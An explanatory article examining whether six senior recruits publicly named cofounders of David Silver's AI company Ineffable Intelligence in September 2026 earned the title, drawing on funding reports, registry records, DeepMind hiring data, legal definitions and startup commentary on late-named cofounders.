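# Ineffable Intelligence's late-named cofounders and the use of titles to recruit AI researchers

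## What is Ineffable Intelligence, and why does it need scarce researchers?

Ineffable Intelligence is a London company that aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. Its chief executive is David Silver, a computer scientist who spent more than a decade at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The company was incorporated in November 2025 and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. It still had no product in September 2026, when six senior recruits appeared in public as its "cofounders". How much that title matters depends partly on what sort of company this is and how badly it needs these recruits.

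### Silver and the "superlearner"

Silver knew Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, from Cambridge. After graduating, he cofounded a video games company, Elixir Studios, and later took a doctorate on computer Go. He consulted for DeepMind from 2010, the year it began, and joined full time in 2013. In *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2026) describes him as one of DeepMind's first employees, which is true only if the consulting years count. People often start working with a young company before they formally join it, and the same ambiguity applies to Ineffable's cofounders.

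His field is reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, usually in a game or a simulation, and receives a reward when the results serve its goal. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and on AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. He was also a key member of the team behind AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II.

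Large language models, the systems behind most current AI products, learn differently. They first learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of human text. Developers then refine them, partly through reinforcement learning, but often with people grading the answers. According to Kahn, Silver objects that both stages limit the system to what people already know or approve of. The usual example is a move AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee, which expert commentators took for a mistake but which later proved a key to its victory. Human graders might well have marked the move down and so trained the program not to play it.

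In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and his former doctoral supervisor, Richard Sutton (2025), turned this into a general forecast that the next generation of AI agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. They wrote that what AI can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*).

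Ineffable exists to act on that forecast. Silver calls the intended system a "superlearner", and Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe it as an agent that learns endlessly from the consequences of its own actions, without human data. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, which co-led the April investment, so they are advocates. Their best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. It scored more than 5,000 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, compared with about 3,700 for AlphaGo. With a gap of 1,300 points, the stronger player should win well over 99 games in 100. But the two programs also differed in design, so the whole gain can't be attributed to learning without human games.

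The Next Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports*, the article that opened the dispute over the titles, raised a more basic doubt by pointing out that reinforcement learning does best where explicit rules determine who has won, as in Go or StarCraft. Most useful work has no such score. Ineffable therefore has a research problem to solve, with no established recipe to scale up, which directly affects whom it needs to hire.

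### A billion dollars and no product

On 27 April 2026, Muvija M reported for Reuters that Ineffable Intelligence had raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round to date. A seed round is a company's first large sale of shares to outside investors. The American venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia and Google took part. The British Business Bank, a state-owned UK development bank, invested $20 million and named Index, EQT, Evantic, Flying Fish, DST Global and BOND among the other backers. Flying Fish, a small Seattle firm, had made the first investment in the company about four months earlier, according to GeekWire.

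The British state also invested through its Sovereign AI Fund. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* doesn't give the size of the stake, but it puts the fund's typical investment at £1 million to £10 million. Sovereign AI (2026) also promised the startups it supports, including Ineffable, access to large public supercomputers and help with visas, which is an advantage for a London company that recruits from abroad.

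Press reports valued Ineffable at about $5 billion, mostly without specifying whether that included the new money. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised Ineffable on the deal, gives a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion, which means the figure includes the new investment. Investors therefore valued the company at about $4 billion before they put their money in. If all $1.1 billion bought newly issued shares, the new investors together hold about 21.6% of the company. This percentage is calculated from the two published figures, as Ineffable has not disclosed its shareholdings.

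Four billion dollars is a lot for a company with nothing to sell. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described Ineffable in June as having "grand ambitions and no product", and The Next Web repeated the point about the product in September. Index Ventures, one of the backers, calls the investment in some ways "the ultimate people bet" in *The Superlearner*. Such announcements are promotional, but Index would probably have mentioned revenue if Ineffable had any. In April, The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence* had already explained that investors in such companies pay for the researcher's credibility, the promise of the idea and the team's record, and treat these as clues to a future breakthrough.

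In April the company's credibility came from Silver. Cooley and the government both named only him as its founder, and Lightspeed's portfolio page, *Ineffable Intelligence*, lists him as "Founder & CEO". Index Ventures wrote that "a remarkable team" had already formed around him, but didn't name its members.

### Why a handful of people can matter so much

By the summer Ineffable had cash and a supplier of computing power. Google Cloud (2026) announced on 16 June that it would provide the lab's infrastructure, though Fortune later placed the announcement in July. The lab still needs researchers to decide which experiments to run.

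To do that, a company needs people who have done something similar before. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, observed that only a fairly small circle of people know from experience how to build the most advanced models, and that a lab's rate of progress can depend on them. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), they are valuable for things a rival couldn't learn from their papers or code. They have judgment about which ideas to pursue, they have run enormous experiments, and other sought-after scientists will follow them. When one training run ties up a large share of a lab's computers, someone who can tell a bad idea from a faulty setup saves a lot of money.

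Ineffable probably needs scarce researchers more than a company that builds language models does. Thousands of engineers now know the standard way to train a language model, but far fewer have trained agents at scale, from scratch, inside simulated worlds. Many of those who have did it at DeepMind in the years of AlphaZero and AlphaStar. This is an inference from the company's plan and DeepMind's record, since nobody has published a count. The six appointments are consistent with it, as four went to Silver's former DeepMind colleagues.

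One or two prominent recruits can also attract more, Axios noted, and one prominent departure can lead to others. Frank Chang of Flying Fish told GeekWire that Silver would "be able to attract the very best talent", citing his pedigree, his character and his promise to give to charity whatever he makes from his stake in Ineffable. Chang was an investor in the company when he said this, but a new lab with no results of its own has little to show candidates besides the people who already work there.

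Nobody has measured well how much any one researcher adds, but what companies pay is a rough guide. Google paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the architecture behind modern language models, and part of his startup's team, but Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026. The scarcity of researchers may not last, because the large labs are trying to automate AI research. Axios reported that the labs still place extraordinary value on the few people who can direct that work, and that competition could intensify if researchers believe they have only a short time before the models begin to improve themselves.

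Ineffable is competing for these researchers with similar companies. The press calls them neolabs, meaning recently founded companies that aim to build frontier AI, often under researchers who left the older labs. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, includes Thinking Machines Lab, cofounded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, and Safe Superintelligence, cofounded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Some neolabs want the same specialists as Ineffable. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked with Silver on AlphaGo, left DeepMind in 2024 to start Reflection AI with Misha Laskin, and Sutton set out in July 2026 to start his own reinforcement learning lab. Huang and Lin called Silver's approach "genuinely contrarian" in April, but The Next Web was calling it crowded by September.

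### How many researchers are leaving DeepMind

DeepMind is the obvious place for Ineffable to recruit. Zeki Data, a British data company, shared an analysis of AI hiring with Fortune in August 2026. In 2022–23, Nolan reported, DeepMind made 49% of the hires for research and advanced engineering jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. No major AI lab had a sharper regional fall in Zeki's data.

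Zeki also compared arrivals with departures worldwide. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve people in these roles for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. The ratios for 2025 were 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, and the published figures do not include how many of them chose a neolab.

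DeepMind still gains more researchers than it loses, and its research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year since 2022. Its share of hires can fall simply because other labs are hiring faster, as OpenAI and Anthropic are. The ratios also make young companies look better, because a lab that has just doubled in size has few staff who have been there long enough to want to leave.

Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies through publicly available information, which may undercount the people in these roles. People don't always update their public profiles promptly, so a move can show up late or under an old job title. Zeki also left out managers and executives, so it may have missed some of the most senior departures, which matter most to a company like Ineffable. The figures are decent evidence that researchers in DeepMind's home region have more places to go than they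 did three years ago, but they cannot show that a title drew anyone away.

The staff who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons. Some mentioned cash-heavy offers from rivals or the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Others regretted that DeepMind had organised itself around Gemini, Google's commercial AI model, and given less priority to open-ended science. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research. A researcher who regrets the focus on Gemini is a natural recruit for Ineffable, which has no product.

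### Ownership, office and title

Startup recruits usually receive part of their pay as *equity*, which is ownership in the company held as shares or as rights to acquire shares. An *option* is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, the *strike price*, and it pays off only if the shares come to be worth more than that. Equity normally comes with *vesting*, so the holder earns it over time and forfeits part of it by leaving early. *Dilution* is the fall in an existing holder's percentage when the company issues new shares. For example, a hypothetical holder of 10% of Ineffable just before the April round would have owned about 7.8% just after it, if all the money bought new shares. In a *secondary sale*, a founder or employee sells existing shares to an investor before the company goes public or is sold, and the seller receives the cash.

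Two legal roles come up repeatedly in Companies House, the UK's public company register. A *director* is legally responsible for running a company but doesn't have to own any of it. A *person with significant control* generally holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, or has comparable control. George Rose, the entrepreneur who set up Ineffable, has held both roles at different times.

A *cofounder* is someone credited with starting a company together with others, though people disagree about what counts as starting it. A *late-named cofounder* publicly receives that title after the company is incorporated and running, regardless of when they agreed to join. *Founding team* is a looser term for the earliest staff, whether or not they are cofounders. *Title inflation* means giving a title more widely than before, so that people can infer less from it about the holder's role, power or ownership.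 In economics, a *signal* is an observable fact that outsiders use to infer something they cannot see, such as a person's ability or commitment.

The Next Web argues that Ineffable gave the title of cofounder to six people who did not found it, as a form of pay that costs less than cash and helps attract more recruits. Ineffable has confirmed the hires but declined to comment further, which leaves open whether people who join a company before it has built anything can fairly be called founders.

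## Who received the cofounder title, and when did they join?

Ineffable's six late-named cofounders are Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt, Heather Gorham, Alexandre Laterre and Junhyuk Oh. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) named them on 7 September 2026, and The Next Web published its objection the same day. Gorham had joined by late April. The other five were at Ineffable by 7 September, but nobody has published when they agreed to join or when they started work. The complaint that they arrived too late to be founders is therefore worded more confidently than the evidence supports.

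### From incorporation to the announcement

Most of the company's early dates come from Companies House, as reported in two articles by Kahn. CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a commercial copy of the registry entry, adds the exact day of incorporation.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | George Rose incorporates Ineffable Intelligence | Kahn; CorpSignals |
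| About December 2025 | Flying Fish makes the first investment | GeekWire |
| 16 January 2026 | David Silver becomes a director | Kahn |
| 30 January 2026 | News breaks that Silver has left DeepMind and that Ineffable is recruiting researchers | Kahn |
| February 2026 | Rose ceases to be a person with significant control | Kahn |
| Late April 2026 | Ineffable announces its seed round; Gorham is already on the "founding team" | GeekWire |
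| July 2026 | Rose resigns as a director | Kahn |
| 27 August 2026 | A report on DeepMind's departures includes Espeholt, and places Czarnecki at another company, Fundamental | Nolan |
| 7 September 2026 | The six appear in the press as cofounders | Kahn; The Next Web |

### Why the man who registered the company is not a cofounder

Rose, who goes by Geordie, is a Canadian serial entrepreneur and technology investor. Silver still formally worked for DeepMind when Rose registered Ineffable. According to Kahn, Silver was on sabbatical for the months before he left and never returned to his old role. Ineffable's registered address was in Altrincham, in north-west England, and there are 1,399 companies at the same address, according to CorpSignals. Ineffable was probably little more than a legal shell at that point.

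Control then passed to someone else. About six months after incorporation, CorpSignals listed a single owner, a UK resident with at least 75% of the company, who had held that position for about four months. The page doesn't name the owner, but the dates and country fit Silver. Rose may still hold a stake too small to count as significant control.

A company spokesperson told Kahn that Rose, a friend of Silver's, had helped to set the company up before becoming an adviser, and that Silver does not consider him a cofounder. Rose doesn't seem to disagree, since his LinkedIn profile and web page both describe him as a "founding advisor". He remained a director until July, three months after the company raised $1.1 billion, so for about eight months he had a more serious legal position than "advisor" implies. But startups are often slow to update their boards, and nobody has reported that he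 made any decisions about research, hiring or money.

Silver may have needed a friend to do the paperwork because a DeepMind employee could hardly register a rival AI company in his own name. This is a guess, and the spokesperson didn't give this reason. If it is right, the date of incorporation is a poor guide to who started Ineffable. Nobody disputes that Silver founded the company, although he became a director two months after it was incorporated.

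### The six appointments

| Person | Previous post | Role at Ineffable | Evidence of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Apps | Technical program and research delivery lead at Google DeepMind | Leads "mission acceleration" | There by 7 September (Kahn) |
| Wojciech Czarnecki | Chief technology officer of Fundamental; before that, researcher at DeepMind | Oversees the science team | At Fundamental on 27 August, according to Nolan; at Ineffable by 7 September (Kahn) |
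| Lasse Espeholt | Google DeepMind; helped build Google's MetNet weather models | Compute, infrastructure and engineering strategy | Had left DeepMind by 27 August (Nolan); at Ineffable by 7 September (Kahn) |
| Heather Gorham | Partner at Flying Fish | Compute, fundraising and operations | There by late April (GeekWire) |
| Alexandre Laterre | Head of research at InstaDeep, a London AI company owned by BioNTech | Oversees research engineering | There by 7 September (Kahn) |
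| Junhyuk Oh | Google DeepMind; reinforcement learning lead on AlphaStar | Runs reinforcement learning | There by 7 September (Kahn) |

Apps, Czarnecki and Oh all worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program. Czarnecki specialised in systems where several AI agents learn to cooperate or compete, and also worked on teams of agents that played capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. That experience is useful to a company that wants its agents to learn together in simulations.

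Oh has the closest recent tie to Silver's research. He was joint first author of an October 2025 paper in Nature that Silver coauthored. According to The Next Web, the team used machine learning to discover a new reinforcement learning rule (the procedure by which a program adjusts itself after a reward) instead of designing one by hand. The rule, DiscoRL, beat every existing rule on a standard benchmark of Atari games. The paper came out a month before Rose registered the company. Oh and Silver may well have discussed the company by then, but the paper isn't evidence that they did, because research usually takes months to get through a journal.

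The six jobs are running the central research programme, leading the wider science team, and managing engineering, computing power, finance and delivery. Together they cover most of what a research company's senior managers do, so "cofounder" at Ineffable may mean something close to "member of the leadership team". The idea that the company gives people the title to attract scarce researchers fits Apps and Gorham less well. Apps managed large research projects at DeepMind after running technology programmes at Barclays and Deloitte, and Gorham came from venture capital.

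Ineffable took part in announcing the six new cofounders. It supplied a group photograph of Silver with all six for Kahn's exclusive article, and its spokesperson was willing to discuss who qualified as a cofounder. The photograph's caption called them "the seven Ineffable Intelligence cofounders", though the magazine may have written it. The Next Web made the announcement sound more furtive than it was, writing that the six confirmed their appointments by "quietly updating LinkedIn" and that the appointments became visible only through those updates.

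### Gorham's change of label

Gorham's arrival is the best documented, and it doesn't fit the claim that all six joined in the summer. In the week of the April funding announcement, GeekWire, citing her LinkedIn profile, reported that she had joined Ineffable's founding team. Kahn reported that she also helped secure the June computing deal with Google Cloud, so she was probably working on it in the spring.

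By September Gorham was a cofounder. The simplest explanation is that she stayed at the company and received a grander title, although GeekWire may have been paraphrasing her profile, which could already have said "cofounder" in April. If the title did change, her joining date did not, and Ineffable or Gorham herself decided some months later that someone on the founding team could be called a cofounder. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of title inflation at the company, and it comes from one person's profile.

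Gorham's case helps Ineffable, because she had worked there for at least four months before the press called her a cofounder. The September announcement therefore doesn't show when she joined, and it may not show when the other five joined either.

Accounts conflict on when Gorham first approached Silver. Kahn writes that she did so in early 2024, and credits the story to GeekWire. GeekWire gives no year but reports that she first reached out after Silver published "The Era of Experience". That paper came out in April 2025, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The Next Web combined the two versions, reporting that she approached him in early 2024 because of the paper, which had not yet been published.

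The paper is the better guide to when Gorham first approached Silver, because GeekWire based its story on an exchange with Frank Chang, her colleague at Flying Fish, and names the particular argument that caught her interest. Unless she saw a very early draft, she approached Silver in or after April 2025, and "early 2024" is probably a mistake. Flying Fish would then have made its first investment within about eight months of that contact, whereas The Next Web's account implies a gap of roughly two years.

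Even on the shorter timetable, Gorham can reasonably claim to have been there at the beginning. GeekWire reports that she and Chang discussed the company's goals, strategy and recruiting with Silver, apparently before he was ready to launch it. No published account describes any of the other five having such conversations. But Gorham was a prospective investor at the time, and investors routinely advise founders on strategy and hiring without becoming founders.

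### Czarnecki's job at Fundamental

On 27 August Nolan described Czarnecki as "now chief technology officer at Fundamental". Eleven days later Kahn wrote in the same magazine that Czarnecki was running Ineffable's science team. The Next Web noticed the conflict and concluded that either he had moved twice within a year or one of the descriptions was out of date.

Fundamental is a San Francisco company that builds AI models for tables of business data, such as sales records and insurance claims. Verdict, a business technology site, dates its founding to October 2024. Headline, a venture capital firm that invested in its seed round, says Czarnecki was part of the company's technical core "from inception". An investor might use that phrase loosely, but it suggests that he left DeepMind around the end of 2024 and spent a year or more at Fundamental before joining Ineffable. So he moved twice,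 probably over nearly two years. Nolan's description may have been slightly out of date by late August, or Czarnecki may have changed jobs within days of it. He could also have held both posts for a while, though nobody has reported that.

The Next Web wrote that four of the six "come from Google DeepMind" and presented them as part of the lab's continuing loss of staff. That is misleading in Czarnecki's case. He is a former DeepMind researcher, as Kahn says, but Ineffable seems to have hired him away from another startup, so at most three of the six came straight from DeepMind.

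His time at Fundamental also makes his cofounder title one of the harder ones for Ineffable to defend. Headline counts him as part of Fundamental's founding team. If he was still Fundamental's chief technology officer in the first half of 2026, he could have played only a limited part in setting up Ineffable, which by then had a chief executive, investors and more than a billion dollars. He might have advised Silver in his spare time, but there is no public evidence of it.

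### The argument against the title

The Next Web's case has six steps, some much better supported than others:

1. Rose incorporated the company, then gave up control and later his directorship. This is reported fact, from Companies House.
2. Ineffable does not regard Rose as a cofounder. This is also reported fact, from the company's spokesperson.
3. The six "arrived this summer". The article states this as fact but gives no source. It is wrong about Gorham and unproven for the other five.
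4. The six therefore did not found the company. This is an inference from their supposed arrival in the summer, combined with an unstated view of what founding involves.
5. "The title works as compensation", because status and equity persuade researchers to move and a founding credit costs less than cash. This is an inference too. The article cites no contract, no job offer and no recruit who said that the title mattered.
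6. The title also helps to recruit the next person. This is a prediction, and the article ends by treating it as one: the test will be whether the next few researchers of this calibre want the title.

The Next Web's claim that the six joined in the summer is weakly supported. Kahn, the source of most of the article's facts, writes that Ineffable "has brought on" the six and that they had recently updated their profiles, but he doesn't say they joined in the summer. People can update their profiles months after taking a job, and The Next Web seems to have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of arrival. It probably didn't check the chronology independently, since it also repeated Fortune's July date for the Google Cloud deal even though its own reporter, Stanciuc, had covered the deal in June.

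Rose registered the company but is an adviser, while people who joined later are cofounders. That makes sense if he was doing a favour for a friend who couldn't yet leave his job. His case shows that Ineffable doesn't treat registering a company as founding it, which is sensible, but not that the other six did anything to deserve the cofounder title.

The claim about compensation could still be true even if the dates are wrong, because a company could use a title to recruit someone in February as easily as in August. But there is no evidence either way on whether the title was part of the bargain. For Gorham it looks doubtful, because she had already joined when the press first called her a cofounder. Unless Silver had promised her the title in advance, it can't have persuaded her to join, though it might have been a reward for staying or for her work since then.

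### Could they have agreed to join much earlier?

People who leave one AI lab for another often can't start right away. A notice period keeps them employed for weeks or months after they resign, and a non-compete clause can bar them from working for a rival for a while after that. Someone might have agreed in January 2026 to build the company with Silver, waited out their obligations to DeepMind, and started at Ineffable in September. They would look like a late hire despite having committed near the beginning.

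Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some of its UK staff to non-competes of up to a year, and paid some of them while they waited. Google said it used the clauses selectively. The report makes the explanation plausible, but no source shows that a non-compete applied to any of these six people.

A DeepMind restriction couldn't cover all of them. Gorham came from Flying Fish and Laterre from InstaDeep, so DeepMind's contracts are irrelevant to both. Czarnecki seems to have left DeepMind around the end of 2024, and even a one-year ban would have expired by about the end of 2025. That probably leaves only Apps, Espeholt and Oh. A restriction might have come from Fundamental or InstaDeep instead, but nothing about either company's terms is public.

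For those three, the length of the non-compete matters a good deal. If one of them started at Ineffable at the beginning of September 2026 after a full year's non-compete, that person would have had to leave DeepMind by September 2025, two months before the company existed and while Silver still worked at DeepMind. With a six-month non-compete, they could have left in March 2026, soon after Silver's departure became public, which seems much more plausible. These dates are only illustrations, since none of the three has said when they resigned. Nolan's article shows that Espeholt had left by 27 August, but not how long before. DeepMind could also have released people early. Google invested in Ineffable in April, so it had some reason not to obstruct the company's hiring.

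The evidence that Ineffable had a team early on is stronger than the evidence that contracts held anyone back. A person who knew Silver's plans told Kahn in January that the company was recruiting researchers. *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), published by the venture firm Lightspeed when it co-led the April investment, says that many of the team had worked with Silver for years "before choosing to build this with him". Apps, Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh would all fit that description, but so would many other people who have worked at DeepMind, and Lightspeed named none of them. Lightspeed also had an interest in making the team sound strong.

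If Lightspeed did mean some of the six, that would suggest they joined early but weaken the non-compete explanation. A researcher whose contract still barred them from working for Ineffable in April would not ordinarily be on its team. Lightspeed might have been counting people who had signed but not yet started. Otherwise, those researchers were free to work there in the spring, and something else delayed the announcement until September. The company may have wanted to present its senior staff together once the last of them had arrived.

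Signed offers or the dates of share grants would settle most of this. CorpSignals lists three registry filings about new shares, dated 12 March, 7 April and 8 May 2026. Filings of this type give the number and terms of the shares issued but don't name the recipients. If Apps or Oh, for example, received some of these shares, the case for an early commitment would be much stronger, but investors in the seed round could have received most or all of them. Neither the company nor any of the six appears to have answered the criticism since The Next Web published it.

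## Does "cofounder" have a fixed meaning?

Neither British nor American company law defines "cofounder", so Ineffable could give the title to almost anyone, provided it didn't mislead investors about what that person had done. The law does define several related roles, and people in the startup business use a few rough tests to decide who counts as a cofounder. Silver passes most of those tests, and Rose clearly passes only the least important one. There is mostly too little public evidence to judge the six late-named cofounders.

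### What the law defines instead

The Companies Act 2006, the main statute on British companies, regulates roles that a founder may or may not hold. A *subscriber* signs the memorandum of association, the short document that creates a company, and agrees to take at least one share. Subscribers are therefore the first *shareholders*, but other people can buy shares years later. The Act treats anyone who in practice occupies the position of *director* as a director, whatever the company calls them. Someone called an adviser can therefore be bound by the rules on directors, and the title of cofounder doesn't by itself make someone a director.

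The closest legal term to "founder" is *promoter*. The Act doesn't define it, but British courts use it for someone who sets out to form a company and takes the steps needed to start it. In an 1880 case about a calico printing company, the judge, Charles Bowen, called it "a term not of law, but of business". But a promoter owes the new company duties of good faith and can't, for example, secretly profit by selling it property. A solicitor who only does the paperwork is not normally a promoter. Silver probably was one, even though he didn't become a director until two months after incorporation. Rose's position depends on whether he did more than the paperwork, and nobody has described his work in detail.

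American securities rules are more exact. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Guide to Definitions of Terms Used in Form D* (2017) reproduces Rule 405's definition of a promoter. A promoter is anyone who, alone or with others, directly or indirectly "takes initiative in founding and organizing the business". The term also covers anyone who, in connection with the founding, receives at least 10% of any class of the company's securities, or of the proceeds from selling that class, in return for services or property. People who receive only underwriting commissions, or are paid only for property they supplied, don't count unless they also took part in the founding.

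The word "indirectly" would cover someone who planned a company while a friend registered it, as Silver probably did. To qualify, a researcher hired later with 1% of the shares would have to show some initiative in founding the business. Rule 405 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) also lets a company call its promoters "founders" if the term reasonably describes what they did. This is about as close as official language comes to regulating the title, and it doesn't restrict whom else a company may call a founder on LinkedIn.

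A California securities rule quoted in JD Supra's *Just Who Is A Promoter And Why You May Want To Know* uses nearly the same words about taking the initiative. Neither definition sets a date by which founding must end, and much of the disagreement about Ineffable is about that date. The six probably joined too late to be cofounders if founding ends at incorporation, but early enough if it lasts until a company has a product.

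### What a registry entry can prove

Companies House records are good evidence of when a company was formed, who its directors were, how many shares it issued, and who declared significant control. For Ineffable, they establish that Rose set up the company, and they rule out some grander claims about the six. About six months after incorporation, CorpSignals listed two directors, one resident in the UK and one in Canada, who are evidently Silver and Rose. Gorham was already at Ineffable by then, so she was on the founding team but not the board. The six may have become directors since, but nobody has reported it.

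The register can't show who had the idea, who persuaded whom to join, or what Silver promised anyone. It also doesn't list employees below board level, and options don't appear among the issued shares until the holder exercises them. Nor does registering a company make someone its founder, since the person who registers it may have no interest in its business. Agents in Britain register thousands of companies and sell them on.

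CorpSignals' page on Ineffable could easily mislead a reader. It labels the company "Solo founder", presumably because the site's software found a single large owner, and says the company "was founded" on its date of incorporation. Neither label is based on knowledge of who started the business.

### Four possible tests

Since the law leaves the question open, people judge whether someone is a cofounder by some mixture of presence, ideas, risk and ownership. The table applies each test to Ineffable. "Unknown" means no public evidence settles the point.

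| Test | Silver | Rose | Gorham | Apps, Czarnecki, Espeholt, Laterre and Oh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present at incorporation | Not yet a director; probably the instigator | Yes | Unknown, though she had early talks with Silver | Unknown |
| Contributed the original idea | Yes | Unknown | Discussed strategy; her own contribution is unknown | Unknown |
| Took risk before funding | Yes, if funding means the April seed round | Took on a director's duties; any money he put in is unknown | Unknown | Unknown, and unlikely for Czarnecki |
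| Has founder-level ownership or power | Almost certainly | Had significant control until February 2026; present stake unknown | Senior job; stake unknown | Senior jobs; stakes unknown |

**Being present at incorporation** is the easiest test to check but the worst guide. Taken literally, it makes Rose the founder and excludes Silver, which nobody accepts, including Rose. The founders of a company like this do not all start on the same day, and even Silver's move was not clear-cut in the weeks around January. Fortune (2026) noted that his personal web page listed an Ineffable email address but still described him as leading reinforcement learning at DeepMind.

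**Contributing the original idea** fits Silver better. Huang and Lin, whose firm co-led the seed round, attribute the "superlearner" to him by name. But he wrote the paper it is based on with Richard Sutton, who is not a cofounder of Ineffable, so contributing the idea is evidently not enough without some work on the company.

Of the six, Oh has the best claim to have contributed to the company's ideas, because of his 2025 paper on discovering reinforcement learning rules by machine. Kahn sees his hiring as a sign that Ineffable will automate some of its own research. If automated research becomes central to the company, Oh will have shaped what it does. It is unknown whether he shaped the plan that investors funded in April.

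Startup investors and advisers tend to care about whether someone took risk before the company was funded. LaunchRock, a company that sells services to new businesses, describes cofounders as people who join "when there is nothing" and hold founder shares, whereas early employees arrive later and receive options and a salary. *Split Equity*, an online guide to dividing shares, similarly treats anyone who joins 11 months after funding as functionally an employee, whatever the company calls them.

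Whether Silver took the risk of founding Ineffable before it had funding depends on which funding counts. Flying Fish invested in about December 2025, when he was still formally at DeepMind, so on the strictest reading he had backing before he gave up his job. If the April round is the dividing line, he took the risk first. The 11-month limit would not exclude any of the six, because they were all at Ineffable within five months of the April announcement and about nine months of the first investment. But joining a company with $1.1 billion is a different sort of risk from joining one with little more than a registered address. The six may have given up a lot to move, including shares in their old employers, though no one has shown that they worked for Ineffable when it might have run out of money.

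**Ownership and power** would be the most informative test if the figures were public. *Split Equity* reports a common view that a founder of an early company should hold at least 10% of its ordinary shares, but the title doesn't guarantee such a stake. *You Need a Co-Founder*, from the startup newsletter The BSList, describes a hypothetical founder who keeps 99% of the shares and all the votes, gives someone else 1%, and calls that person a cofounder.

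CorpSignals listed a single owner, probably Silver, with a stake of at least 75% in Ineffable. If this figure refers to shares and still held after the April round, in which the new investors bought about 21.6%, everyone else had at most 3.4% of the issued shares between them. Divided equally among the six, that is less than 0.6% each, even if Rose kept nothing. This calculation is illustrative and could easily be wrong, since the 75% may refer to votes, the entry may date from before the round, and the six could hold large options that the register doesn't show. At face value, though, it suggests that none of the six owned as many shares as a founder usually does in the spring.

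It is also hard to tell from the title how much power a cofounder has. SaaStr's *Is 5 Co-founders Too Many When Raising Venture Capital?* advises a company with five founders to keep only two or three of them in top executive posts and let the others keep the title and their equity. Ineffable's six do have senior jobs. If running a central part of the company is enough to make someone a cofounder, they qualify, but so would any senior manager hired next year.

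### The argument over late naming

Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a site for people who build business-software companies, is the best-known defender of late cofounders. He would let two kinds of latecomer use the title. A "Slightly Late Founder" plays such a critical part in the first six months that they add about as much as any founder. An "Ex Post Facto Founder" may join one to three years in, when the company already has millions of dollars in revenue, but does so much of the work and earns so much respect that they become the chief executive's right hand.

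He also wrote SaaStr's *What Is a Fair Amount of Equity for a Late Co-Founder*, where he calls such people "wonderful" and insists that no rule requires a cofounder to be there on the first day. He argues that few people can carry a company alone, and that someone who takes over part of the chief executive's burden is doing a founder's work, even if they arrive "after the fact". The software developer and writer swyx adds in *The Traction vs Trust Equation of Cofounder Dating* that surprisingly many well-known companies gained cofounders late.

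Ineffable's first six months ended on 19 May 2026. Gorham was there before that date and, by Kahn's account, worked on the computing deal, so she could well be a "Slightly Late Founder". Whether the other five qualify depends on their start dates, which are missing. Lemkin's later category, the "Ex Post Facto Founder", fits them awkwardly because it describes someone who earns the title by doing the job for a while. If some of the five started in August or September, they got the title before they had done that work. Lemkin's advice on equity is looser, and would allow a company to hire someone as a cofounder in its first year or two if their commitment and skill were exceptional. So he can be quoted in Ineffable's favour, but more easily for the people who had already been there some time.

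The venture investor Ben Casnocha, in *Who Should Get the Title “Co-Founder” at Your Startup?*, also recommends being generous, but he is franker about the drawbacks. One is what he calls "the issue of the truth". If a company succeeds, people will ask whose idea it was and who was in the room. A chief executive who has shared the title must then maintain that the whole group started the business, and must always call himself a cofounder rather than the founder. Ineffable has already had this problem, since the government and the company's own lawyers named Silver as its only founder in April, and by September there were seven.

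Casnocha is writing about a company's first few employees, when the company will probably fail and should do almost anything to attract good people. He thinks more startups should have four or five cofounders, and points out that LinkedIn had five. His reasoning carries less weight for Ineffable, which may badly need particular researchers but has a billion dollars and can pay them.

The argument for a stricter rule is that a person either founded a company or didn't. Carta, which manages share records for startups, says in its guide *Building your founding team* that chief executives come and go but a company's founder never changes. On this view, naming a later recruit as a cofounder is a small falsehood, however much that person goes on to contribute. A company has other ways to honour an important recruit, such as the title "chief scientist", which makes no claim about who founded it.

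That view is right that readers take "cofounder" as a statement about the past. But it needs a date when the founding ended, and for a research company with no product, any date is somewhat arbitrary. A sensible compromise is to count someone as a cofounder if they helped decide what the company would be before its plan, money and leadership were in place. Silver did, and Gorham may have. The others also have a fair claim if they had agreed to join by the spring and were helping to plan the research, but not if they first spoke with Silver after the seed round.

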